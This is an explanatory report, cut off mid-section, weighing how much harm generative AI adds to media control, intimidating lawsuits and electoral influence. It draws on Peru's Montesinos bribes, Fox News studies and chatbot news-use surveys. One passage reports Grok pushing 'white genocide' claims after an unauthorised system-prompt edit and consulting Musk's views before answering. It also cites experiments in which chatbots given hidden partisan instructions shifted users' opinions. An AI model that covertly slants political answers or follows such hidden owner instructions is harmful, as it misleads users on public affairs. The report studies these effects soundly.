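# How much harm does generative AI add to media control, lawsuits, targeted advertising and electoral rules?

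## What is being compared, and what counts as added harm?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Examples include chatbots such as ChatGPT, image generators and voice-cloning programs. These systems learn from large collections of existing material. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) point out in *Misinformation reloaded?* that people often cannot tell their output from human work. Scholars, governments and technology companies have warned that this output could mislead voters on a large scale and distort elections.

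People with money or public office shaped opinion and silenced critics long before generative AI existed. Four of their older methods are the natural comparison for it, namely media control, lawsuits, targeted advertising and electoral rules. This report calls them the established channels.

Controlling the mass media means deciding what an audience does and does not hear about. The owner of a region's only television station might, for instance, tell the newsroom to drop a report on a friend's building contracts. Legal intimidation works through the expense and worry of a court case. For example, a waste company sues a local blogger over a post about fumes, and the blogger, who cannot pay a lawyer for a year, deletes it even though a judge might well have found it lawful. Lawyers call such a case a SLAPP, a strategic lawsuit against public participation. Targeted advertising shows a message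 to selected people, as when a candidate pays a social network to show an advertisement about fuel prices only to commuters in two suburbs. Electoral rules determine who may vote, where district boundaries run and how votes turn into seats. A governing party that splits a hostile neighbourhood among three districts may gain a seat without persuading any voters.

### Baseline, added harm and substitution

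Any figure for the harm that generative AI does through these channels depends on what it is compared with. The baseline is the harm that would occur with existing tools if nobody used generative AI. Added harm is the harm that occurs with generative AI minus that baseline:

added harm = harm with generative AI − baseline

Added harm can be negative, for example when fact-checkers gain more from the software than forgers do. Researchers also use the terms "marginal risk" and "uplift", but according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), uplift most commonly means a change in what people can do once they have access to AI. A person who can now write a threatening legal letter in a minute has gained a capability, but does no harm with it until they send the letter.

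Substitution is the use of AI for something people would have done anyway by other means. For example, a campaign might generate the picture on its leaflet instead of paying an illustrator. The illustrator loses a fee, but voters receive much the same leaflet, so AI has not added to any harm the leaflet does to public opinion.

Once generative AI is in general use, nobody can observe the baseline, so researchers have to estimate it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one procedure, designed for deliberate attacks. Analysts break the risk into factors, such as the chance that each tactic succeeds and the damage from each success, and estimate them for attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then judge how far AI shifts each factor, and a computer combines their estimates by repeatedly drawing random values from the ranges they gave. The result is a spread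 of possible values, which suits the subject better than a single number.

Arguments about AI and democracy often confuse three questions: how much harm a channel does in total, which of two channels does more, and how much harm AI adds to each. Some invented figures, in arbitrary points of harm, show how different the answers can be. Suppose that control of television does 1,000 points of harm a year without AI and 1,010 with it, while forged audio recordings do 20 points without AI and 80 with it. Television does far more harm with or without AI, but AI adds 60 points through forged audio and only 10 through television. Knowing that television does more damage than deepfakes (realistic media fabricated or altered with AI) therefore does not tell us whether AI made matters worse. The choice of scale can also mislead, because harm from forged audio has quadrupled while harm from both channels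 together has risen by about 7 per cent.

AI use can also be widespread and add little harm. If every campaign in a country lets a chatbot draft the emails that its staff used to write, the added harm may be close to nothing. Counts of AI-made items are therefore poor evidence of harm. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports that deceptive items make up only a fraction of the political deepfakes in circulation, even at election time.

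### The marginal-risk framework

The most developed method for estimating added harm comes from a separate dispute over the release of AI models that anyone may download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps, adapted from threat modelling in computer security, for assessing how much danger these open models add. It compares them with closed models, which people can reach only through the developer's own service, and with older technology such as web search.

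1. Identify the threat. Analysts name the misuse, describe how someone would carry it out, and say who that someone is, since a lone hacker and a state agency have different resources.
2. Establish the existing risk. Fraud, propaganda and forged pictures all occurred before the new models, and their present scale gives any addition its proper size.
3. Establish the existing defences. These include technical measures such as spam filters and legal ones such as criminal penalties.
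4. Look for evidence of added risk. A model that recites biological facts already on Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk, and an email filter may stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it. The risk grows where the model makes something new possible, or where the volume of material overwhelms the people who deal with it.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition. Defenders adapt too, sometimes with the same models.
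6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how fast the models will improve or how much they will cost to run.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies, each on a different misuse, and judged the analysis incomplete in six. They stressed that these studies might still be right but did not, on their own, demonstrate an increase in risk. Their comments on Musser's 2023 study of disinformation apply directly to politics. Musser showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but did not cover the cost of distributing it (running accounts and avoiding the platforms' moderators), which Kapoor and colleagues thought likely exceeded the cost of writing.

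They also worked two cases through all six steps, with opposite results. For sexual images altered without the subject's consent, the existing risk was already large. Forgers had long used Photoshop, and users of a single Telegram bot had made over 100,000 such images of women with older techniques. But people could adapt open models to depict a particular person, amateurs could use the result on an ordinary laptop, and good defences were hard to find. The added risk was therefore considerable even though the existing risk was large.

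An estimate of added harm needs a date, because the evidence can change. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk from automated searches for software weaknesses as low, since attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the new ones too, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. Two years later, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found strong evidence that criminal and state-backed groups were using AI in their attacks, and described an AI system that had found 77 per cent of the flaws planted in real software for a competition.

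The approach has spread. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged this way, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) still weighs openness against its marginal risks at each stage of its procedure. When the six steps are applied to the established channels, only the point of comparison changes, from closed models to editors, lawyers, advertising buyers and the people who draw electoral maps. The method has limits, some of which Kapoor and colleagues set out themselves. It has no rule for trading risks against benefits, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Critics add that a baseline that rises with each new model can hide growing total risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives this warning about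 model releases.

### From making a message to changing a mind

Musser's study dealt with the first step, in which someone makes a message. Other people then come across it, some of them believe it, and a few act on that belief. Generative AI clearly lowers the cost of making the message, but whether it adds harm depends on the later steps.

The American political scientist John Zaller gave the standard account of those later stages in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), which separates receiving a message from accepting it. *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a one-page summary of the theory, defines receiving a message as being exposed to it and understanding it. Accepting it means letting it count towards one's own opinion, and people tend to resist arguments when they can see a conflict with their existing leanings. A voter who scrolls past a forged photograph has not received it,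 while a loyal supporter who studies the photograph and dismisses it as a smear has received it but not accepted it.

The share of voters whose opinion a message changes is the share who receive it multiplied by the share of recipients who accept it. If a tenth of the electorate receives a message and a twentieth of those people accept it, one voter in 200 has changed an opinion. A message that is twice as convincing but reaches half as many people changes the same number of opinions.

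Zaller's chapter *How citizens acquire information and convert it into public opinion* offers the model only as a plausible approximation, and tests have supported some parts of it better than others. *The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005) used interviews from the 1988 Canadian election, which was fought mainly over a free-trade agreement with the United States. It found that 65 per cent of the politically best-informed third of voters knew where the parties stood, compared with 30 per cent of the least-informed third, much as the model predicts for receiving. It did not support Zaller's more specific claim that well-informed people are better at accepting only what suits their leanings, but the distinction between receiving and accepting does not depend on that claim.

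Participants in persuasion experiments have agreed to pay attention, so a message may have a larger effect on them than it would outside the study. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, asked twelve academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in such an experiment would remain if it ran as an ordinary YouTube advertisement. The median answer was about 14 per cent, and the answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. Chen and colleagues also found that attracting people to a political chatbot cost far more than the computing. They spent 199.74 dollars on advertisements on Meta's platforms and got 55 conversations, or roughly 3.60 dollars each, while the computing for a conversation cost about 5 cents.

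The chain differs in other channels. A legal threat only has to reach one person, who can hardly ignore it, so the difficulty of reaching people gives no protection. A redrawn electoral boundary takes effect without anyone having to receive or accept a message.

### A forged photograph

An invented example shows how much depends on the audience. Suppose that a forged photograph of a candidate taking an envelope of cash costs 300 dollars to make by hand and nothing to make with AI, and that one viewer in a hundred believes it and switches sides. Both prices are realistic. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts the cost of recreating each deceptive item without AI at a few hundred dollars at most. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the man who cloned President Biden's voice for a robocall in January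 2024 said it took 20 minutes and cost one dollar.

The first case is a single forger who has 10,000 followers and would have paid the 300 dollars anyway. The handmade photograph and the AI version would each reach all 10,000 followers and move 100 votes, so using AI saves the forger 300 dollars and adds no harm. This is pure substitution. The added harm stays at zero only if the forger doesn't spend the savings on reaching more people. At 50 dollars per thousand views, the price that campaign practitioners gave Chen and colleagues for YouTube advertising in the 2024 season, 300 dollars buys another 6,000 views, which would move another 60 votes at the same rate of belief.

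Suppose the low price also draws in more forgers. At 300 dollars, ten people in the region think a forgery is worth paying for. Each reaches a separate 10,000 viewers, and together they move 1,000 votes. When the price falls to zero, another 190 people join in, with perhaps 500 followers each. If these newcomers reach viewers no forger had reached before, they add 95,000 views and 950 votes. The harm nearly doubles, although no newcomer moves more than five votes. If they only compete for the 100,000 views that the original ten already had, the total stays at 1,000 votes.

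Even then, people whom nobody would have spent 300 dollars to smear, such as a school-board member or a neighbour, are now possible targets. A local fact-checker who can examine 20 pictures a month could once check all ten forgeries, but can now check only a tenth of the current number.

Simon, Altay and Mercier believe that political misinformation resembles the case of the fixed audience. They argue that attention is finite and falsehoods were already abundant and free, so demand limits how many people consume them and extra supply mostly goes unseen. They acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from rich democracies with competitive media. Bengio and colleagues cite a supporting figure, that only around 1 per cent of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated, but this would leave out forgeries that nobody recognises as AI-made. Altered sexual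 images show the other pattern, since lower prices and less need for skill brought in many new producers and new victims.

### Votes, seats and silence

The photograph changed votes, but votes are only one measure of these harms. Studies of advertising and chatbots usually report changes in opinion or voting, in percentage points. Electoral rules affect how many seats each party wins. Media control and lawsuits leave stories unpublished and people afraid to speak.

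Conversion between these units is unreliable even where they seem close. A thousand extra votes can change the result in a seat with a majority of 400 but not in one with a majority of 20,000. Opinions don't turn into votes at a steady rate either. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) cites work by Gabriel Lenz in which party supporters adopted their leaders' positions on major issues but then gave those positions little weight when they voted. Unpublished stories are even harder to measure, because a successful threat leaves little evidence. A deleted blog post may survive in an archive, but there is no such trace of a post the blogger decided not to write. Counting intimidated people also gives a reporter who had a bad week the same weight as one who left the profession.

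Combining these harms into a single figure would require deciding how many votes equal one abandoned investigation, or how many frightened witnesses equal one legislative seat. Measurement cannot settle this, because the answer depends on what one thinks elections and a free press are for, and two people who agree on every fact may answer differently. Adding the harms together also risks counting one twice. Suppressing a report on corruption matters partly because the report would have changed votes, so the same effect could be counted under both media control and elections. Readers also had a claim to know what the report said, however they meant to vote.

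Comparing harms measured in the same unit avoids these problems, because we can subtract the votes moved without AI from the votes moved with it. When the units differ, one channel is indisputably worse than another only if it does at least as much damage on every measure and more on at least one. Otherwise, the ranking depends on how much weight each kind of harm gets, and anyone who offers a ranking should state those weights.

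## How much can control of press and television change, and are chatbots a new channel of that kind?

Suppressed stories are hard to count, but Peru has records of bribes paid to suppress them. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the country's intelligence service in the 1990s under President Alberto Fujimori, bribed judges, politicians and news executives. He made many of them sign for the money, and filmed the meetings so that he had a hold over anyone who turned against him. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to calculate how much he paid each group between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was to win Fujimori a third term.

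### What Montesinos bought

| Group | Typical monthly payment (US dollars) | Estimated monthly total (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Television channels | 500,000 to 1.5 million for a large channel | more than 3 million |
| Politicians | 5,000 to 20,000 | less than 300,000 |
| Judges | 5,000 to 10,000 in the higher courts | about 250,000 |

The total for judges is a guess. The known payments come to about 100,000 dollars a month, and McMillan and Zoido assumed that another 26 judges, for whom they had no amounts, received similar sums. The television total is also approximate, because they describe the payment to Channel 5 as similar to Channel 2's 500,000 dollars a month but also list a 9-million-dollar contract for Channel 5. Neither uncertainty is nearly large enough to close the tenfold gap between the two totals.

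The contract with Channel 2 was dated 6 November 1999 and ran until 9 April 2000, the day of the first round of the presidential election. It named Montesinos only as "the Contractor", and he held the only copy. In return for 500,000 dollars a month, the channel's owners agreed to go through the headlines and contents of each day's news with him before it went out. They could not broadcast an interview, debate or report featuring a candidate without his written approval, and he could veto any journalist. Late payments carried a penalty of 1 per cent a day for the first week and 5 per cent after that.

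Besides paying cash, Montesinos persuaded a bank to refinance the debts of two channels, helped another with a lawsuit, and directed government advertising to friendly outlets. One tabloid received 3,000 to 4,000 dollars for each front-page headline. When the opposition candidate Alberto Andrade gave a press conference, none of the channels Montesinos had bribed showed it, and Montesinos told an associate that the press conference "never existed".

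One owner, Baruch Ivcher, refused. He held a majority stake in Channel 2, which in 1997 began broadcasting reports on torture by the intelligence service and on Montesinos's income. Ivcher later said he had turned down a $19 million bribe. The government stripped him of his Peruvian citizenship, so he could not legally own a television channel, and a compliant judge gave control to the minority shareholders. This silenced the channel but also led to demonstrations in Lima and a critical resolution in the US House of Representatives.

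Montesinos left a few outlets alone, including the newspaper *El Comercio* and its cable station, Channel N, which had only tens of thousands of viewers. In September 2000 an opposition congressman obtained a tape of Montesinos paying a politician to change sides. Channel N showed it repeatedly, the bought channels eventually aired it too, and the government collapsed.

### What the price of a bribe measures

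Television cost the most to disable, so McMillan and Zoido conclude that it was the strongest check on the government. But a high price can have other causes, several of which they examine.

The owners were richer than the judges and politicians, so a few thousand dollars a month would hardly have interested them. McMillan and Zoido doubt that the owners' wealth is the whole explanation, because the channels were heavily in debt. Other accounts of the period give debt as the reason the owners were willing to sell. If so, companies with less debt would have cost even more.

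The sellers also differed in bargaining power. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000 and needed ten more votes for a majority, which Montesinos could seek from any of the 69 opposition members. He bought 12 who changed parties and five who stayed in their parties as informers, so he had votes to spare and did not depend on any one member. Similarly, he needed only three of the five Supreme Court judges to decide a case. A single popular television channel, however, could expose him even if he had bought all the others, so the last owner to sell could ask as much as the first.

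Another reason, according to McMillan and Zoido, is that television informs everyone at once. People who learn of a crime on the evening news also know that their neighbours have learned of it, and they are more willing to protest if they expect others to join them. McMillan and Zoido argue that controlling the judges was worth nothing to Montesinos while the media were free, that controlling the media alone was worth something, and that controlling both was worth more. This is a plausible reading of events, but the bribes cannot confirm it, because Montesinos never tried to govern with bribed judges and a free press.

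A price shows only the minimum the buyer thought the purchase was worth. Montesinos evidently valued television at 3 million dollars a month or more. He may have valued a majority in Congress just as much, but he never had to pay that much for it. He also didn't have to spend carefully, since his bookkeeper said 8 to 9 million dollars a month was reaching the intelligence service by 2000. And he could misjudge what was worth buying, as his neglect of Channel N showed.

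The records show that he and his circle thought they needed every large channel. At a 1999 meeting with generals and television executives, an associate said, "If we do not control the television we do not do anything." We cannot tell from the records how many votes this control brought him, and many observers thought the 2000 election was also rigged in other ways. To measure a channel's effect on votes, researchers need to compare people who could receive it with similar people who could not.

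### Measured effects of television

The launch of Fox News in October 1996 allowed such a comparison. The channel was well to the right of the other American networks, and it reached viewers through local cable companies, which added it at different times. By 2000, one large company offered it in 32.5 per cent of the towns it served, and another, which had signed with Fox later, in 7.5 per cent. So neighbouring towns with similar politics could differ in whether they had the channel. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan studied 9,256 towns and compared how the Republican share of the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in those with the channel and those without it.

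Fox News raised the Republican vote share in the 2000 presidential election by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns that had it. That is small compared with the 3.5-point swing to the Republicans in those towns between 1996 and 2000. Only about 35 per cent of households could receive the channel in 2000, so the national effect was 0.15 to 0.2 points, or around 200,000 votes. This was still probably enough to decide the election, because George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

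DellaVigna and Kaplan also estimated a persuasion rate, which is the share of viewers not already voting Republican whom the channel convinced to do so. In one calculation, having Fox News available raised its audience by 12.7 percentage points and the Republican vote by 0.42 points. Dividing the second figure by the first, with a small correction for turnout and existing Republican voters, gives a rate of 3.4 per cent. Another calculation gives 8.3 per cent. Both count anyone who remembered watching in the past week as a viewer. If viewers must have watched for at least half an hour, the audience is much smaller and the rate rises to between 11 and 28 per cent. The effect on votes is therefore much better established than the effect on each viewer.

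The main risk in such a study is that Fox News might have arrived first in towns that were already moving to the right. DellaVigna and Kaplan checked for this and found that the towns that had the channel in 2000 had not swung to the Republicans between 1992 and 1996, before it could have influenced them. However, an earlier draft of the study found no effect, so the result depends to some extent on the data and methods. Later work is consistent with the published version. In *From viewers to voters*, Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2024) followed the channel's influence from 2000 to 2020 and concluded that it had moved Americans' ideology and party identity to the right and had helped Republican candidates at several levels of government.

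The effect can be far larger where there is less choice. Before Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared areas with and without NTV's signal, whose reach varied for reasons largely unrelated to politics. Where people could watch NTV, the government party's vote was 8.9 percentage points lower, the main opposition parties' combined vote was 6.3 points higher, and turnout was 3.8 points lower.

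These effects are more than ten times as large as those of Fox News. Russia differed from the United States in many ways, including weaker party loyalties, but the number of other channels probably explains part of the gap. Fox News joined a crowded market, and DellaVigna and Kaplan found that it had less effect in towns with more cable channels. NTV was the only national channel giving viewers another side. A government that takes over the last independent channel can therefore expect to gain much more than an owner who adds a partisan channel to a crowded market. The state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV in 2001.

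Neither study observed what individual viewers learned. Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight* and Lempinen's *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (2022) describe an experiment that tested this directly. In September 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch its rival CNN. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and almost no CNN, and recruited 763 people. A random 40 per cent of them received 15 dollars an hour to watch CNN for four weeks, if they could answer questions about the programmes. This group watched an average of 5.8 hours a week and got about 12 of 15 questions right.

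These committed conservatives distrusted CNN, but after watching it they became more likely to support voting by mail and less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal ballots. Many theories had predicted that they would reject what they heard. Their rating of Donald Trump on a feeling scale fell by 3 points, and they became more likely to agree that Fox News would not report something bad that Trump had done. But the month of watching CNN had no detectable effect on how they voted, and two months later most had gone back to Fox News and to their earlier opinions.

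*Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (Broockman and Kalla, 2025) reports the final results, which again show substantial learning and more moderate attitudes on the subjects CNN covered. *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy* (Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in Türkiye, where much of the press is loyal to the government. The researchers introduced people to online outlets from the other political side for seven months. Participants read more of these outlets, and their ideological positions became more moderate.

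### Why a habit can outweigh a message

The Fox News viewers changed their minds within a month and changed back within another two. This suggests that the effect of a single message wears off quickly, while a channel that people watch every day keeps renewing its effect. Suppose that a week of viewing moves a person's opinion by one point, and that half of any change fades each week. A single week's viewing leaves half a point after seven days and almost nothing after two months. A person who watches every week settles at 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 points and stays there as long as they keep watching.

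Habitual viewing also gives a channel a ready audience. Someone who forges a photograph has to find an audience each time, and an advertiser has to pay for one, but the Fox News viewers in the experiment were already watching about 14 hours of prime-time programmes a week. Not all of them had chosen the channel for its politics. Broockman and Kalla (2025) argue in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption* that people can become regular viewers of a partisan channel because of its non-political qualities, even when they do not fully share its slant. Such viewers are easier to influence than loyal supporters, because fewer of the channel's arguments conflict with what they already think and fewer of them have already decided how to vote.

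A news source that people follow regularly can mislead them by leaving things out, which a single message can hardly do. Broockman and Kalla found that in September 2020 Fox News said little about the severity of the coronavirus epidemic in the United States, while CNN said little about the agreements that Trump had helped to arrange between Israel and two Arab states. They call this partisan coverage filtering. Fact-checkers have no false statement to correct when a channel omits something, and viewers who rely on that channel have no reason to suspect that anything is missing. The contract with Channel 2 also worked partly through omission. Five of the ten duties it gave the channel were bans on showing political material without Montesinos's approval.

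This helps to explain why media control is more serious than a comparison of individual messages would suggest. Generative AI would make the old kind of control only slightly cheaper. Montesinos had staff who transcribed the news around the clock and counted how much time it gave to each side. Speech recognition and a language model could now do that job for very little, but it was a trivial part of his costs. He also had to bribe the owners or force them out, and software would not reduce the bribes. The change would be larger if people began to get their picture of politics from chatbots.

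### How many people get news and politics from chatbots

Chatbots have gained a mass audience faster than television did. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* reports a 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, which found that 49 per cent of US adults used chatbots, up from 33 per cent in 2024. Ownership is concentrated in a few companies. Of the adults surveyed, 44 per cent had used OpenAI's ChatGPT, 24 per cent Google's Gemini, 17 per cent Microsoft's Copilot and 14 per cent Meta AI.

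Most of this use has nothing to do with public affairs: people ask for recipes, computer code and help with letters. In the same survey, 13 per cent of American adults said they used chatbots to get news (Pew Research Center, 2026). The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 per cent of people across the countries it surveyed used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, but only 1 per cent called AI their main source of news.

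Far more people still get news from older media than from chatbots. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that in the Reuters Institute's survey of 48 markets, 54 per cent of people got news from social media and video networks, 52 per cent from television and 51 per cent from news organisations' own websites and apps. Including people who got news from chatbots raised the social media and video figure only to 56 per cent. Since 10 per cent of people use chatbots for news, most of those users must also get news from social media or video networks.

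The rate at which Americans are taking up chatbots for news is less clear. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that in an August 2025 survey, 9 per cent of adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes and 75 per cent never did. Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026) puts the corresponding figures for July 2026 at 19 and 61 per cent. The two organisations sampled different people, so the difference may not reflect rapid growth. Press Gazette, reporting on the Reuters Institute's survey, notes that the increase elsewhere has not extended to Britain or the United States. In a Pew poll described in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, 1 per cent of Americans would turn first to chatbots for breaking news, compared with 36 per cent who would go to their preferred news organisation.

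Survey questions about news also miss some political use of chatbots. A woman who asks a chatbot which party would do more about her rent may not think of this as getting news. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) asked British adults about the week before the 2024 general election. Up to 13 per cent of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look for information relevant to their choice. In separate experiments, they found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the internet, so in that setting chatbots did no apparent harm compared with internet search.

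The Reuters Institute found that getting news from chatbots is most common among the young (17 per cent in the youngest age group and 5 per cent in the oldest), people extremely interested in news, and people at both ends of the political spectrum. Many of these users follow other sources closely, which limits the damage one slanted source could do.

People who use chatbots for news want more than the latest headlines. Forty-two per cent ask follow-up questions, 34 per cent ask for summaries, and 33 per cent ask whether a news source is reliable. Questions about reliability rank especially high in places with restricted or distrusted media, including Hong Kong, Turkey, Hungary and Romania. The owner of a television channel can ignore or attack a rival newspaper, but viewers do not usually ask the channel whether to believe that newspaper. Anyone who could bias a chatbot's judgement of sources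 would influence how its users read those sources.

### Slanted models and the people who can slant them

Experiments show that a chatbot's slant can affect what its users think even when they have not asked for an argument. Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave American Democrats and Republicans either a neutral chatbot or one with hidden instructions to lean left or right. The participants talked to it while forming opinions on little-known political topics and dividing a city's budget between services such as education and public safety. Those who used a slanted chatbot moved towards its side more than those who used the neutral one, even if they belonged to the opposite party.

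AI writing assistants can also change people's opinions. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and was set to favour one answer. The suggestions changed both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Participants in neither study were arguing with an opponent, as they do when researchers tell a chatbot to persuade them.

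Both experiments measured opinions soon after a short session, on subjects where many participants had no firm views beforehand. They show that slanted answers can influence people, but not how long the influence lasts or whether it changes votes. Nobody has yet paid people to switch chatbots for a month and then followed them after they switched back, as Broockman and Kalla did for television.

Chatbot owners have already interfered with political answers, or at least had the means to. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Two months later the Associated Press reported that a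 new version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question.

Governments have acted more openly. China's rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid material that incites the overthrow of the state. When *The Guardian* tried the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, it would not answer questions about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The order covers only government purchases, so companies can still sell other versions to the public. Critics feared that firms would adjust all their models to suit such a large customer.

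The Chinese rules resemble Montesinos's contract, since the state sets the limits in advance and can punish a company that ignores them. The American order uses the government's buying power, as Montesinos did with his advertising budget, but its terms are published and US courts can review them. The Grok incident required neither bribes nor threats, because the change came from inside the company. One edit to the chatbot's instructions altered its answers to every user at once, whereas Montesinos had to meet television executives every day to plan the evening news. Generative AI makes this part of media control easier, but only for someone who already controls a popular model.

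The edit was also easy to discover, because Grok posts many of its replies in public and thousands of people saw the strange answers within hours. A subtler slant in private conversations would be harder to notice, since no two users see the same text and nobody can read all the output the way a rival journalist could watch Channel 2. Outsiders can ask a model the same political questions hundreds of times and compare the results, but they will find only what they think to ask about, and an omission is as hard to detect in a chatbot as in a news bulletin.

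### Choice, competition and trust

Competition now limits the power of any one chatbot, because users can switch to another in seconds, and many do. In the United States, 49 per cent of adults use chatbots, and the shares of adults who have used ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI add up to 99 per cent, so the average user has tried about two of the four. If cable television is a guide, this competition should reduce the effect of a slanted model. Competition protects people less where the government blocks foreign services and binds every domestic one to the same rules.

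Chatbots also depend on reporting by others. If owners have suppressed a story everywhere, a chatbot cannot find it. If the story has appeared abroad, a chatbot may help readers get round domestic control. About a third of people who use chatbots for news say one reason is to have news translated into their own language. For readers whose local press is controlled, chatbots could well reduce the harm from that control.

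This dependence could hurt news organisations if people read the chatbot's answer and never visit the source. Poorer companies would then be easier to buy. Debt may have made Peru's channels willing to sell, whereas *El Comercio*, which was in good financial health, stayed independent. The evidence is still thin. In a Reuters Institute survey of 27 markets, 4 per cent of people said they always or often click through from chatbots to the original source, compared with 19 per cent for search engines, but the gap is mostly because few people use chatbots for news. Only about 9 per cent do, so nearly half of those users say they always or often click through, although people may overstate how often they click.

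Low trust in chatbots may not protect people from their influence, because people can absorb some facts and miss others from a source they say they do not trust. According to the Reuters Institute, only 20 per cent of people trust news from chatbots, while 37 per cent trust most news most of the time. Among people who use chatbots, however, 44 per cent trust the news they provide. The Pew Research Center found American users more doubtful. About half of those who get news from chatbots at least sometimes see items they think are inaccurate, and only 24 per cent find it easy to tell what is true. But the Fox News viewers who watched CNN changed their beliefs about the election and the epidemic, even though their opinion of the channel did not improve during the month.

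The Fox News study allows a rough estimate of how much slanted chatbots could matter in an American election. In 2000, 17 per cent of Americans surveyed said they had watched Fox News in the past week, not far above the 13 per cent who now get news from chatbots. If every chatbot favoured the same party and persuaded these users at the lower rates that DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated, 3 to 8 per cent, that party's share of the vote would rise by about 0.4 to 1 percentage point. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 1 per cent of people rely mainly on chatbots for news. If they made up the same share of voters and only they were persuaded at these rates, the gain would be less than a tenth of a point.

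The higher estimate is probably too high for now. It assumes that an occasional question has the same effect as hours of partisan television each week, and that rival companies would all slant their models in the same direction. If one model leaned left and another right, much of the effect on the vote would cancel out, though their users' political views might move further apart. The effects would not cancel out in a country that permitted only one chatbot, or several under one set of rules. The closer comparison for such a country is Russia in 1999, where the presence of one television channel made a difference of almost nine points.

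## How do lawsuits silence critics, and does generative AI make that cheaper?

Control of television works through owners and editors, but a lawsuit can stop a story that both want to publish, even if the person who sues does not win. Index on Censorship's *SLAPPS*, a guide for people who may be facing a strategic lawsuit against public participation (SLAPP), explains that these suits look like ordinary claims for defamation or breach of privacy.

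Anyone who is sued has to answer the claim or risk losing by default, and usually needs a lawyer. According to CJR's *The SLAPP Problem Is Worse Than We Thought* (2025), a years-long libel case nearly bankrupted the Center for Investigative Reporting, an American non-profit newsroom. A small Wisconsin newspaper came close to bankruptcy after it reported that a local businessman had used an anti-gay slur at a county board meeting. Claimants can also sue reporters personally, which puts the reporters' savings and homes at risk. The Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia was facing more than 40 suits, most of them from politicians and their business associates, when a car bomb killed her in 2017.

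Many claimants never go to court. Instead, a lawyer writes to the critic, demanding that they withdraw an article and naming the sum the client will otherwise seek. *A 2024 Report on SLAPPs in Europe* (2024) notes that these letters routinely forbid the recipient to publish or discuss the threat. The report is by the Coalition Against SLAPPs in Europe (CASE), an alliance of more than 110 non-governmental organisations.

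### Why a weak claim can work

A reporter who thinks only about money should publish a story if

value of the story > expected defence cost + (probability of losing × damages)

A critic's expected defence cost is the cost of fighting a lawsuit multiplied by the chance of being sued. The probability of losing is the chance that the critic is sued and then loses the case.

Suppose a developer has bribed a planning official, and a large newspaper and a freelance reporter both have the evidence. The story is worth 100,000 euros to the newspaper in sales and reputation, and 20,000 euros to the freelance in fees and future work. Defending a suit would cost either one 120,000 euros, and the developer would have a 10 per cent chance of winning 200,000 euros in damages. At first, both put the chance that he will sue at 10 per cent. Then his lawyer sends each a letter, and they raise their estimate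 to 50 per cent.

| | Before the letter | After the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Expected defence cost (euros) | 12,000 | 60,000 |
| Probability of losing × damages (euros) | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Total (euros) | 14,000 | 70,000 |
| Newspaper's decision | Publish | Publish |
| Freelance's decision | Publish | Drop the story |

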